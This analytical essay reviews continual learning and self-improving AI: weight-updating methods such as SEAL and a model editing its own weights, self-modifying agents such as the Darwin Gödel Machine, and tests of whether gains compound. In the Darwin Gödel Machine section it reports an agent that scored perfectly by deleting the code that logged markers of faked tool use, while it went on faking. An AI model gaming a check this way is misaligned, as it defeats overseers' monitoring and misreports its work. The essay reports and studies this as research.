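The clearest forecast with a deadline is still from Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who, Transformer reported, expected a "satisfying" solution to continual learning in 2026. He didn't define "satisfying", but by November the forecast looked likely to fail. No leading company seems to have released a model that gains new skills through ordinary use and keeps its old ones. Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of those companies, still list continual learning among the clear practical limitations of today's models. In May, Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argued that the field had long focused on the wrong problems and that people were still better than AI at the real ones.

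Douglas could argue that better memory systems and services like Trajectory's, which retrain a model on a customer's work, make him partly right. He might know of unpublished results, and a company could announce something in December. But if there were already a satisfying solution, a business would not need to pay a start-up to retrain a model for contract analysis.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel more cautiously forecast a first, limited version in 2026. That forecast has done better, though so far mostly because of smaller companies.

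If Douglas's prediction fails, people should put less trust in confident predictions from inside AI companies. Suppose someone began 2026 giving equal weight to two views, one with a 90% chance of a satisfying solution that year and one with a 10% chance. If the year ends without a solution, they should give the first view only 10% of the weight. The failure would be much weaker evidence against a solution in 2027 or 2028, because the slower view may also allow for one then.

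## Experiments in which models change their own weights

Researchers already test methods for continual learning on small models, and in some of these experiments a model's weights keep changing after ordinary training ends. The experiments differ mainly in how much the model decides. In test-time training, a fixed rule updates some weights as new text comes in. In SEAL, the model writes the text it will train on. In the November 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues, a model wrote code that changed its weights directly, without training.

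### Learning from a document while reading it

The oldest form of test-time training for language models is dynamic evaluation. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced it in 2010 for recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry forward a summary of what came before. Researchers normally freeze a network's weights before they measure how well it predicts a document. In dynamic evaluation, the network predicts each token as usual, and then a program takes one training step on the token that actually came next:

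θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(θₜ₋₁), where ℓₜ(θ) = −log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the t-th token, and ℓₜ is high if the network gave that token a low probability. This is the update rule from pretraining, applied to a single document in reading order. The program scores the network's prediction of each token before training on that token, so the training cannot improve that prediction's score.

If a character in a novel has a very unusual surname, a frozen network will give the name a low probability whenever the last mention has dropped out of its context. With dynamic evaluation, each mention makes the name a little more probable, and this effect can outlast the context. *Dynamic Evaluation*, a reference page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists rare names, unfamiliar kinds of text and personalisation among the cases where the method is most useful. It tentatively suggests that the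 benefit in past work was about equal to that of a tenfold scale-up.

The method requires no change to a network's design or original training, but it has fallen out of fashion. According to the page, this is because developers prefer models that are simple to deploy and can handle many requests at once. A company can run one frozen model for thousands of users, but a model that learned from each user's text would need separate weights for each user.

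Long contexts are also a strong alternative to weight updates. *Dynamic Evaluation* acknowledges that a model with a large enough context will outperform one that updates its weights but has a short context. It argues for updates mainly on grounds of efficiency. A model that has already learned from the earlier text might need only thousands of tokens of context to match one that needs millions, though this is a conjecture based on how related methods scale.

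Another drawback is that the rule trains on every token, even those irrelevant to the task. The page proposes keeping the user's request at the start of the context during updates. The model's predictions would then depend partly on the request, which should help the weights retain relevant information.

### A small network inside a layer

Dynamic evaluation applies extra training to a network that nobody designed for it. Some newer designs build the learning into the network, by giving a layer a memory that is itself a small network. For each token, the layer computes a key k (a kind of label), a value v (what to store under that label) and a query q (what to look up). The memory f has its own weights W, and the layer updates them as it reads:

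W ← W − η ∇‖f_W(k) − v‖²

output = f_W(q)

The simplest possible memory multiplies the key by a single weight, W. Suppose W starts at 0, k is 1, v is 4 and η is 0.25. The first update moves W to 2, so a query of 1 now returns 2. Repeating the same pair moves W to 3, then to 3.5. Larger prediction errors cause larger updates, which is why Google's Titans design changes its memory most when an input is surprising.

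Developers pretrain the rest of the network in the usual way, including the weights that compute k, v and q. Pretraining sets these outer weights so that the inner memory will quickly learn things that help with prediction. The outer weights stay fixed when the model is in use. The inner weights change as the model processes each input and normally return to their starting values when the next input begins.

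Google's Nested Learning, announced in November 2025, extends this idea to several speeds. Some parts of the network update often and others only after long stretches of text, so the slower parts can keep information that the faster parts soon overwrite. This resembles the brain's division of work between the hippocampus and the neocortex. Google's researchers built a test model called Hope on this principle and reported that it modelled language better than a transformer of similar size. But their models had around a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

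Widely available models already use simpler versions of such a memory. Most layers of Qwen3.5, a family of open models, use a design called Gated DeltaNet, in which the memory is one matrix that a similar rule corrects after each token. The matrix resets with each new input, so Qwen3.5 is not a continual learner. Test-time training becomes lasting self-modification only if someone keeps the updated weights, and then the problem of forgetting returns.

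### SEAL: writing the training data

A model can keep its weight updates and still fail to learn facts from a document. Yang describes learning from small, specialised collections of text as highly data-inefficient, and addresses this by rewriting a small collection into a larger, more varied one before training. In SEAL, the model learns to do this rewriting itself.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare the idea to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. Their main experiment gives the model a short passage and asks it to list implications. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, one implication is that work began around 1924. The list is called a self-edit. An inner loop then trains the model on it:

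θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

where SE is the self-edit and SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, here with low-rank adaptation. The program then takes the passage away and asks the updated model questions about it.

An outer loop uses the answers to teach the model which self-edits work. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. For each self-edit, the program trains three copies of the model with different random seeds and averages their test scores. It then fine-tunes the original model to write self-edits more like the best one for each passage, and repeats the process with new passages. Because the program discards the copies that learned the facts, the outer loop makes the model better at writing self-edits but doesn't add the facts from the passages to it.

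Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
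| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on SEAL's notes worked about as well as training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With 974 questions, SEAL's lead of 0.7 points for single passages is well within chance, but its lead of 4.4 points for 200 passages is more convincing.

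The outer loop accounts for less of the improvement than this suggests, because a person could get a similar gain by rewording the instructions. In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues tried different instructions. The original model scored 49.3% when they asked for a "long list" of implications, and 49.4% when they asked it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. Both beat SEAL's 47.0% without any reinforcement learning. Two rounds of the outer loop still raised the score for every instruction they tried, by between 2.5 and 11.4 points, and the best combination reached 55.6%.

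Even 55.6% is low for this task. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could fully understand them when they were in its context. A company that needed the model to answer questions about a short document would get much better results by including the document in the prompt.

In the second experiment, a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose the settings for its own training on ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles, and existing tools produced the training data. The model decided which altered copies of the examples to train on, such as rotations and reflections, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% without any weight updates. With settings chosen by people, it was correct 100% of the time.

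The ARC result shows that a model can learn to choose reasonable settings for its own training, but it is little evidence of how many ARC puzzles the model could solve. The test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. With five attempts at each puzzle, the 72.5% success rate means 29 successes out of 40.

SEAL also takes a lot of computation to train. Judging a single self-edit requires fine-tuning a model and testing it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a program can check the answer to a maths problem almost instantly. For a fairly small model and 50 short passages, one round needs 750 such trials and takes about six hours on two H100 chips.

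Every passage also needs questions with known answers, or the outer loop has nothing to reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This might work well for facts, but it would be harder for a skill like negotiation, where a model that can't identify what it lacks could easily write the wrong test.

To measure forgetting, the SEAL researchers gave the model eight passages in sequence, updating it after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually but never collapsed. They hadn't trained SEAL to retain anything, and they think penalizing forgetting in the outer loop might help. The run with 200 passages avoided this problem by training on all of them together, which is closer to ordinary training than to learning in sequence.

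### A model that writes new values into its weights

SEAL's model chooses what to learn from, but gradient descent still computes the new weights. Fan and colleagues removed gradient descent. Building on a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and others, in which a frontier model edited a much smaller one, they asked whether a model could edit itself. They mainly tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5.

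Each session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 maths problems. The model can then write Python code that reads and replaces its weights, but the software blocks gradients and optimisers. The model can also make 20 requests to run the network, either to answer practice problems or to inspect hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The changes apply to a separate copy, so the model writing the code stays the same throughout the session.

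About 80% of the model's graded answers hit the 4,096-token limit per answer before finishing, but 96% of those it finished were correct. In its sessions, the model therefore mostly looked for ways to finish more often.

A helper function offered one kind of edit:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, u is a vector of length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit rescales only the part of the output that points along u. If a layer's output is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the new output is (1.5, 4). With α = 1, the first number would be 0. With α = 5, it would be −12, reversing that part of the output and making it four times as large.

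In one session, the model computed u as the difference between the average hidden states of 20 answers that had finished and 20 that had run out of tokens. If that direction partly controls whether the model keeps going, weakening it might help the model stop. Edits to the late layers, where the two kinds of answers differed most, mostly made things worse. Removing 5% of the direction at layer 8 raised accuracy on new problems slightly, from 57.2% to 58.3%.

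The model tests such edits by answering the same problems with the same random seeds before and after. For m problems, with dᵢ as the change in the share of correct answers to problem i, the estimated effect and its standard error are

δ̂ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − δ̂)² / (m(m − 1)) )

Small tests can easily mislead. Suppose a model answers each of four problems twice, before and after an edit. If the edit adds one correct answer on each of two problems and changes nothing on the others, the estimated improvement is 25 points, with a standard error of 14. In one early session, an edit helped on ten problems that the model had picked because its answers to them looped, but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, and the model withdrew the edit.

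After these early trials, Fan and colleagues added a safeguard. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it on 256 problems that the session can't access, and the model then decides whether to submit it. Of eight such sessions, five ended without an edit. In three of those five, no edit passed the model's own tests. In the other two, the extra check measured an improvement of only 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

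The other three sessions each submitted an edit, which Fan and colleagues tested on 490 new problems with eight answers per problem. Session 1's edit gained 0.5 points, which could be chance. Session 2's gained 4.0, and session 8's gained 6.6 (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1).

Session 2 used the formula above with α = 5, which strongly reversed a direction in the last layer. Session 8's edit, which produced the largest gain, instead added 0.5 to one setting in each of the 48 Gated DeltaNet layers. According to the model's own explanation, this makes the layers' memory fade faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

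### Where the 6.6 points come from

Readers can use the figures Fan and colleagues report to check whether the edits improved the model's answers or only helped it finish more of them. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, so the accuracy of finished answers is the share of all answers that were correct divided by the share that finished.

| Model | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
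|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
| Session 2's edit | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Session 8's edit | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

The accuracy of finished answers stayed at 86%, so essentially the whole gain came from finishing more answers. The newly finished problems might be harder than average, in which case the constant accuracy could hide a small improvement in reasoning, but the results can be explained without one.

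Repetition loops explain only part of this. Fan and colleagues describe an answer in which the original model repeated one sentence 549 times, until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. But only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, while 33.6% ran out of tokens. Even if session 8's edit had stopped every loop and made all of those answers correct, it would have gained only 5.6 points. At least one point must have come from answers that were too long but not repetitive.

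Fan and colleagues' edits probably added no new knowledge, since a model can't store a theorem by adding 0.5 to the same setting in 48 layers. They improved how the model used abilities it already had. SEAL's updates, by contrast, add facts that the model didn't have, although not very reliably.

Such an edit can still be worthwhile because the edited model needs no extra instructions or software, and unlike a larger token limit, the edit doesn't add computation to every answer. But the token limit has a much bigger effect on these scores. On the same 256 practice problems, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increased the original model's score from 18.8% to 61.7%. It would be useful to compare the edits with a still higher limit, or with a simple rule that discourages repetition.

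### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with large random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The researchers told the model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupted, and gave it no access to the originals through its tools.

The model first guessed, wrongly, that the fault was in the first few layers. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with that matrix's median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix, and at most about 162 times in the others it checked. The model wrote code to limit extreme weights to 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image tasks not used in the session,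 the repair raised accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

A healthy copy of the model made this repair, although Fan and colleagues compare it to an injured animal recovering. The damage was also unusually easy to spot, because the noise was strong enough for a simple outlier check to find. They chose a level that broke the model after finding that noise less than a third as strong barely reduced its accuracy.

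The repair didn't recover the lost information either. The repaired rows were no more similar to the originals than random numbers would be. Limiting their values was enough because the rest of the network still worked once huge values no longer swamped it. Applying the limit to the damaged matrix alone raised accuracy to 55.0%, so the model's changes to the other 19 matrices made the repair considerably worse.

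The model still did real debugging. It formed a wrong theory, tested it, dropped it and found the cause without a procedure designed for this kind of fault. Engineers could use the same ability to look for faults in other software or other models, without having the model modify itself.

### What four model sizes show about scale

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller Qwen3.5 models, and all of them failed:

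- **2 billion parameters.** About 90% of the code runs in its session failed. It wrote that it was a text model with no weights it could edit, and it never changed anything.
- **4 billion.** It added random noise to its weights and made other guesses. In 17 tests, the edited model didn't solve a single problem, while the original solved 40–50%. It kept adding changes anyway, and withdrew them only at the end.
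- **9 billion.** It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't notice any harm. The edit it submitted cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite its own weights emerges with scale, but their comparison is uneven. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which made each test slow, the largest model failed to improve itself, as did the smaller ones. It succeeded only after they lowered the limit to 4,096, which gave it time for many more tests. They didn't try the lower limit with the smaller models.

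The largest model also had many more chances. With the extra check in place, two of its eight sessions produced a clear improvement. Each smaller model had one complete session on its own undamaged weights. A smaller model with the same success rate would fail in a single session about three times out of four.

The smaller models' mistakes make this explanation unlikely, though. A model that kept adding changes after its tests showed 0% accuracy wasn't just unlucky. The repair task also used the same limits for every size, and only the largest model succeeded. The evidence supports only the conclusion that, within this family, the largest model was much better at running experiments and acting on the results, which is roughly what you would expect from a model that is better at programming. Four sizes from one family, with a jump between 9 and 27 billion parameters, can't show whether the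 ability appears suddenly or keeps growing in larger models.

### Eight sessions from the same starting point

Every session started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed, so the sessions are better described as eight attempts at the same task, of which the last happened to score highest. Fan and colleagues instead present them as a sequence in which accuracy only rises, from 57.8% after session 1 to 61.3% after session 2 and 63.8% after session 8. Three different scores from independent attempts have a one in six chance of coming in rising order.

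Nobody has shown what happens when an edited model edits itself again. The gains might add up, or the second edit might fix the same answers as the first. The two best edits work by reducing the number of unfinished answers, and eventually there would be few left to finish. Fan and colleagues suggest further rounds as future work.

They also tested the edits to the undamaged model only on mathematics. An edit that makes a model's memory fade faster could plausibly hurt its ability to follow a long conversation or find a detail in a contract. They checked that the benefit of the repair carried over to images, but for the 6.6-point edit, it matters more whether other abilities got worse.

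The paper is dated 19 November 2026, and no independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have appeared yet. A well-equipped university group should be able to replicate it fairly easily, since the model's weights are public and each of the best sessions took a few hours on one GPU.

### Updates that have to last

A useful continual learner would need to make hundreds or thousands of updates, and small losses would then matter a great deal. If each update erased a constant fraction f of the model's earlier abilities, the share left after N updates would be

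(1 − f)ᴺ

If each update lost 0.5% of what remained, only 29% of the original would be left after a year of one update per working day, or about 250 updates. If each update lost 0.01%, 98% would be left. Real forgetting is unlikely to be this regular, but the calculation shows how small the loss from each update has to be.

SEAL's test of eight updates is too imprecise to distinguish these two cases. At the higher rate, the model would lose about 4% of its earlier performance over the eight updates, which is less than two percentage points if its accuracy started in the forties. Most of the test's measurements have standard errors of two to four points.

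A convincing experiment would start with a model close to the frontier and update it hundreds of times, each time teaching it something different, such as a programming library, a client's procedures or a new branch of mathematics. The new material should include skills as well as facts. After each update, researchers would retest the model on everything it had learned from earlier updates and on a wide range of its original abilities. They would also compare it with a frozen copy that had the same material as searchable notes, since a company could use notes instead of updating the model.

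No published experiment seems to have done this. An AI company may have tried it privately, and a good result would be valuable enough to keep secret for a while. Published experiments demonstrate some of the parts. SEAL adds facts but forgets some of them within eight updates. Fan and colleagues' model can test a change and reject it, but it starts over each time. A developer could combine the two by letting a model write its own lessons, train on them and undo any update that damages earlier abilities. Retesting would take more computation as the list of abilities grew, and undoing a harmful update would also erase whatever the model had learned from it. Many developers avoid the problem for now by building agents that learn through their code and notes while the weights stay frozen.

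## Agents that rewrite their own code and memory, and whether the gains compound

An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour, because its behaviour also depends on its harness. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists context, memory, tools and workflow among the things such an agent can change. After a failure, the agent can write down a lesson and look it up before a similar task. It can also save working code as a reusable skill, rewrite its own standing instructions, or edit the program that decides when to call the model. These changes take effect at once and need far less compute than retraining. Most such agents keep a change if it improves their score on a test.

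### One full cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a change to a real agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a programming test.

They started with one very simple agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then went through 80 rounds of the same cycle:

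1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the log of a task it attempted, chooses one general improvement and writes it up like a bug report.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the new agent on 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more tasks, and the most promising agents get another 140.
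5. Any agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The original agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. One descendant added a command that replaces a single passage, and many later improvements built on that agent. Another change made the agent try again if its fix was empty or altered only the test files.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. An open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

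Picking the best of many noisy scores makes improvement look larger than it is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that a loop that tries 99 useless changes would still show a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations, if the errors are independent. On 60 tasks with a true success rate of 20%, that would be about 13 percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points, so luck can't explain most of its gain. Its best agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that wasn't used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

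Some improvements carried over less well. In a separate run, the system evolved an agent on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini model and raised its score from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues switched both the evolved agent and the original to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they scored 33.3% and 32.0%, respectively. Many of the changes may only have made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

The process also broke many agents. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. In another run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the model from pretending to use tools. They detected the pretence with markers in the logs and told the agent not to change the markers. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, but it still pretended to use tools.

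To test whether self-modification mattered, the researchers ran a simpler version in which the original agent made all the edits, and it reached 39.0%. Letting the editing agent improve as well added 11 points, but that run cost more than twice the simpler version's $10,000. The simpler version's gains had tapered off quickly, so spending more on it might not have closed the gap, but nobody tested this.

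The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed throughout, but later systems have changed this part too. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, because the agent that codes best doesn't necessarily produce the best descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the edits. Hyperagents use about 33 million tokens per 100 rounds, not counting testing, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

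### What agents keep when the work changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine practised one kind of task at a time and never had to hold on to an earlier skill while learning another. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested agents on work that kept changing. They gave each agent 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of another, without telling it that anything had changed. After each task, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. All the agents used Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights, but they edited their harnesses in different ways:

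- **ReasoningBank** writes a lesson after each task. Before a new task, it retrieves the lesson from the most similar earlier one.
- **GEPA** rewrites a section of advice in the prompt, which the model sees on every task.
- **Meta-Harness** can edit its prompt, memory, skills and controlling code. It accepts an edit only if the edit raises its score on the current kind of task.

The agents worked through four series of tasks. In one, they queried three databases in turn. In another, they handled two kinds of request that needed the same tools but different behaviour. A third moved from simulated science experiments to tool use and then to a database. The fourth and longest combined several of these changes over 200 tasks.

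After each block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the series, including kinds the agent hadn't practised yet. Let A(t, k) be the accuracy on kind k after t tasks, and Bₖ the accuracy of the original agent. If there are K kinds and the block for kind k ends after τₖ tasks, plasticity is

P = (1/K) Σ [A(τₖ, k) − Bₖ]

This is the average gain on each kind of task immediately after practising it. Stability measures the damage from practising other kinds:

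S = −(1/K) Σ (Iₖ + Fₖ)

Iₖ is how far accuracy on kind k falls below its original level, on average, before the block for kind k begins. Fₖ is how much accuracy the agent loses on kind k between the end of that block and the end of the series. Neither can be negative, so the best possible stability is 0.

| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
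| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over the four series. GEPA learned the most and did the most damage, because it puts every lesson into a prompt that affects every task. In the longest series, two blocks of database work led it to add instructions to explore the data before answering. These instructions lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on requests it hadn't practised yet, in which the user leaves out necessary information, because the agent searched for the information with its tools instead of asking the user. Once those requests arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice into one that was less than a third as long. By the end, its 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared.

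Forgetting was worst when two kinds of task looked alike. In the series with two kinds of request, the first kind leaves out information that the agent should ask for. The second kind includes everything, and the agent is penalised for asking unnecessarily. Before any practice, the agent asked for missing information about 5% of the time. After it practised the first kind under GEPA, it asked 30% of the time and its accuracy on those requests rose by 15.5 points. After it then practised the second kind, it asked only 11% of the time and kept only 2.5 points of that gain.

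The rule "Ask if something is missing, and otherwise go ahead" covers both lessons and would easily fit in the prompt. GEPA failed here because it overwrote a rule that it should have narrowed, not because it lacked space. This looks a lot like Tsvi's worry that LLMs accumulate corrections without repairing the concept behind them, though a stronger model than Flash might find the combined rule.

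ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones. By the end of the same series, it retrieved a lesson from the other kind of request in 52% of tests with missing information, because the two kinds were worded too similarly for any similarity threshold to separate them. ReasoningBank's gain on the first kind fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. It showed no forgetting when the kinds of task were very different, such as science experiments and databases.

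Meta-Harness was very stable in two of the series, mainly because it rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen, Huang and colleagues removed that check, its stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in one series and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the other. Mixing the kinds of task, which prevents much of the forgetting in ordinary training, didn't help GEPA. Its final gain in the longest series dropped from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the different kinds still competed for room in the prompt.

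Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. The unmodified agent scored 77.1% on one kind of request in one series and 79.2% in another. But the large losses on similar-looking requests are hard to explain as noise, and 200 tasks is little work compared with months in a job. The experiment had no agent that updated its weights on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that weight updates would do better. But it makes it less plausible that a company could get continual learning just by letting an agent edit its own notes.

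### A test for compounding

Even an agent that never forgot anything might improve more and more slowly. Gains compound if each round makes the next round's gain larger when the resources stay the same. Suppose the first round adds 10 points and each later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), or 10n if r = 1

| r | First four gains | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds |
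|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 74.4 | 259.6 |

With r = 0.5, the total levels off at 20 however long the loop runs. With r = 1, the system improves steadily, as it might if a human team of fixed ability kept working on it. Improvement accelerates only if r is above 1. The points have to come from a scale without a maximum, such as the computing power a better method saves. A percentage score can't go above 100, so gains on an ordinary benchmark must eventually shrink even if the system is getting better at improving itself.

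Unequal resources between rounds can also distort r. If the first round gains 10 points and the second gains 15, r seems to be 1.5, but if the second round used three times as much computing power, the gain per unit has halved.

Later rounds also start from a different system. A better system may be harder to improve, which would hide progress in the improver, the part that proposes the changes. It may also be easier to improve, in which case gains could grow while the improver stayed the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that watching a single run can't separate these explanations if the system and the improver always change together. Their solution is a swap test, in which an old and a new improver each work on identical copies of one system with the same budget. If g(s, I) is the average gain when improver I works on system s, the test measures

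g(s, I_new) − g(s, I_old)

A positive result means the new improver is better, at least for that starting system. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the improvers' advantage keeps growing.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver, the 11-point difference measures the value of letting the improver change over a whole run. It can't show that the agent from round 80 was better at improving a given system than the agent from round 1, because the two versions soon had different agents to work on.

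### What the published results show

Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for swap tests in studies available by 17 October 2026. They found 90 studies that called their own systems recursive self-improvement, and 26 of these claimed that the improver had got better. Only four of the 26 ran a swap test with equal budgets. An AI assistant did much of the initial classification, and when it disagreed with the human coder, a third reader nearly always sided with the human. The count of swap tests is more reliable, because an independent person checked the relevant studies.

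The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI. Its original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, while its updated improver raised an identical copy's score by 7.2 points. Gains could accelerate if each new improver had a similar advantage over the last, but a single comparison doesn't show that they will.

Other swap tests were less encouraging. In STOP, a program that improves programs, the self-improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral models. AIDE² compared an agent the system had discovered with one people had designed, using each as the improver. They ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

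Most results from consecutive rounds suggest that r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, is below 1. ECG-RSI, which revises the way it produces training data, gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third, so r was 0.23 and then 0.13. If r stayed at 0.13, all later rounds combined would add less than 0.1 points. Another system, DataFoundry, performed best after two rounds, and a third reduced its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

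These declines don't prove that the improvers stopped getting better, since the systems may have run out of easy gains. Two studies came closer to testing compounding by giving several generations of improver the same starting point. Both reported that later improvers did better, but neither stated that the improvers had equal budgets.

The September survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu et al., 2026) is consistent with these results. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later ones, but it doesn't find that existing studies establish reliable acceleration. Much of the uncertainty comes from missing tests, so the published results don't rule out r above 1 either.

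Running the missing tests fairly would take a lot of resources. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* calls for comparisons that match total resources, including those used to train the improver. An improver that finds 50% more gains per run might still not be worth creating if that took more resources than running the old one for longer.

### Evidence from whole laboratories

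AI companies use AI throughout their research, so compounding might show up in their overall progress even if it doesn't in small experiments. A July 2026 survey, also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, summarises the stages Anthropic describes: people write all the code, then use chatbots, then coding agents, then agents that delegate work to other agents. In the final stage, agents would design and train their own successors.

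Anthropic's index suggests rapid movement along this path. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic reported both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

The index measures who leads the work, not how fast the work goes. Even if the 26% referred to research time and Claude completed its share instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming people still needed as long as before for the other 74%. Claude would have to do half the work to double the speed under the same assumptions. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. The 26% is therefore compatible with another Anthropic finding, reported in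 a system card, that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration.

A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months isn't enough to show compounding, since a share can grow quickly just because people adopt a useful tool, and it can't go above 100%. Faster progress wouldn't be enough evidence either while companies are also spending more on computing power and staff. Applying the compounding test to a laboratory would mean checking whether the same budget buys a larger advance than it did a year earlier, and whether that increase is itself growing.

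In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is some reason for caution. OpenAI produced these data too, and AI could have improved in ways that this one set of tasks doesn't measure. Still, if AI were already sharply accelerating AI research, you would expect these results to be among the first to improve.

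### New paradigms or better versions of the old one

Automated research could bring a paradigm change closer even if its gains don't compound, provided that it is aimed at finding one. So far, most published systems improve what already exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine found better ways to edit files, retry failed fixes and choose among several solutions, but it didn't change the model's weights. Of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit, 65 dealt mostly with tasks whose results can be checked by a program or against a reference answer. A new way of learning is harder to judge, because its main benefit might appear only after months of use.

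*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* tries to evolve an optimiser, a procedure that searches for good solutions, from scratch. This comes closer to inventing a learning algorithm than adding a tool to a coding agent does. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions of their system will rewrite their own training scripts, but left this out because training models is so expensive.

Some evidence also suggests that keeping ideas that look bad at first could help automated research find a new paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues warned that an important method may do worse than existing ones in a small test. A loop that always builds on the current best would probably discard such a method. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weaker agents, and its best agent's ancestry includes two dips in performance. A version that always chose the highest-scoring parent reached 39.7%, compared with 50.0% for the full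 system.

But keeping weak ideas is affordable only if testing them is cheap. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. A new kind of network might need a training run costing millions of dollars before it showed any advantage over a transformer, and having AI write the code faster wouldn't avoid that expense. Automation therefore lowers the cost of small improvements much more than the cost of deep changes. It could still help indirectly if AI took over routine engineering and researchers spent the time they saved on stranger ideas. We can't tell from Anthropic's 26% whether that is happening, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without any of it being about new ways to learn.

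## What safety methods assume about a model that does not change

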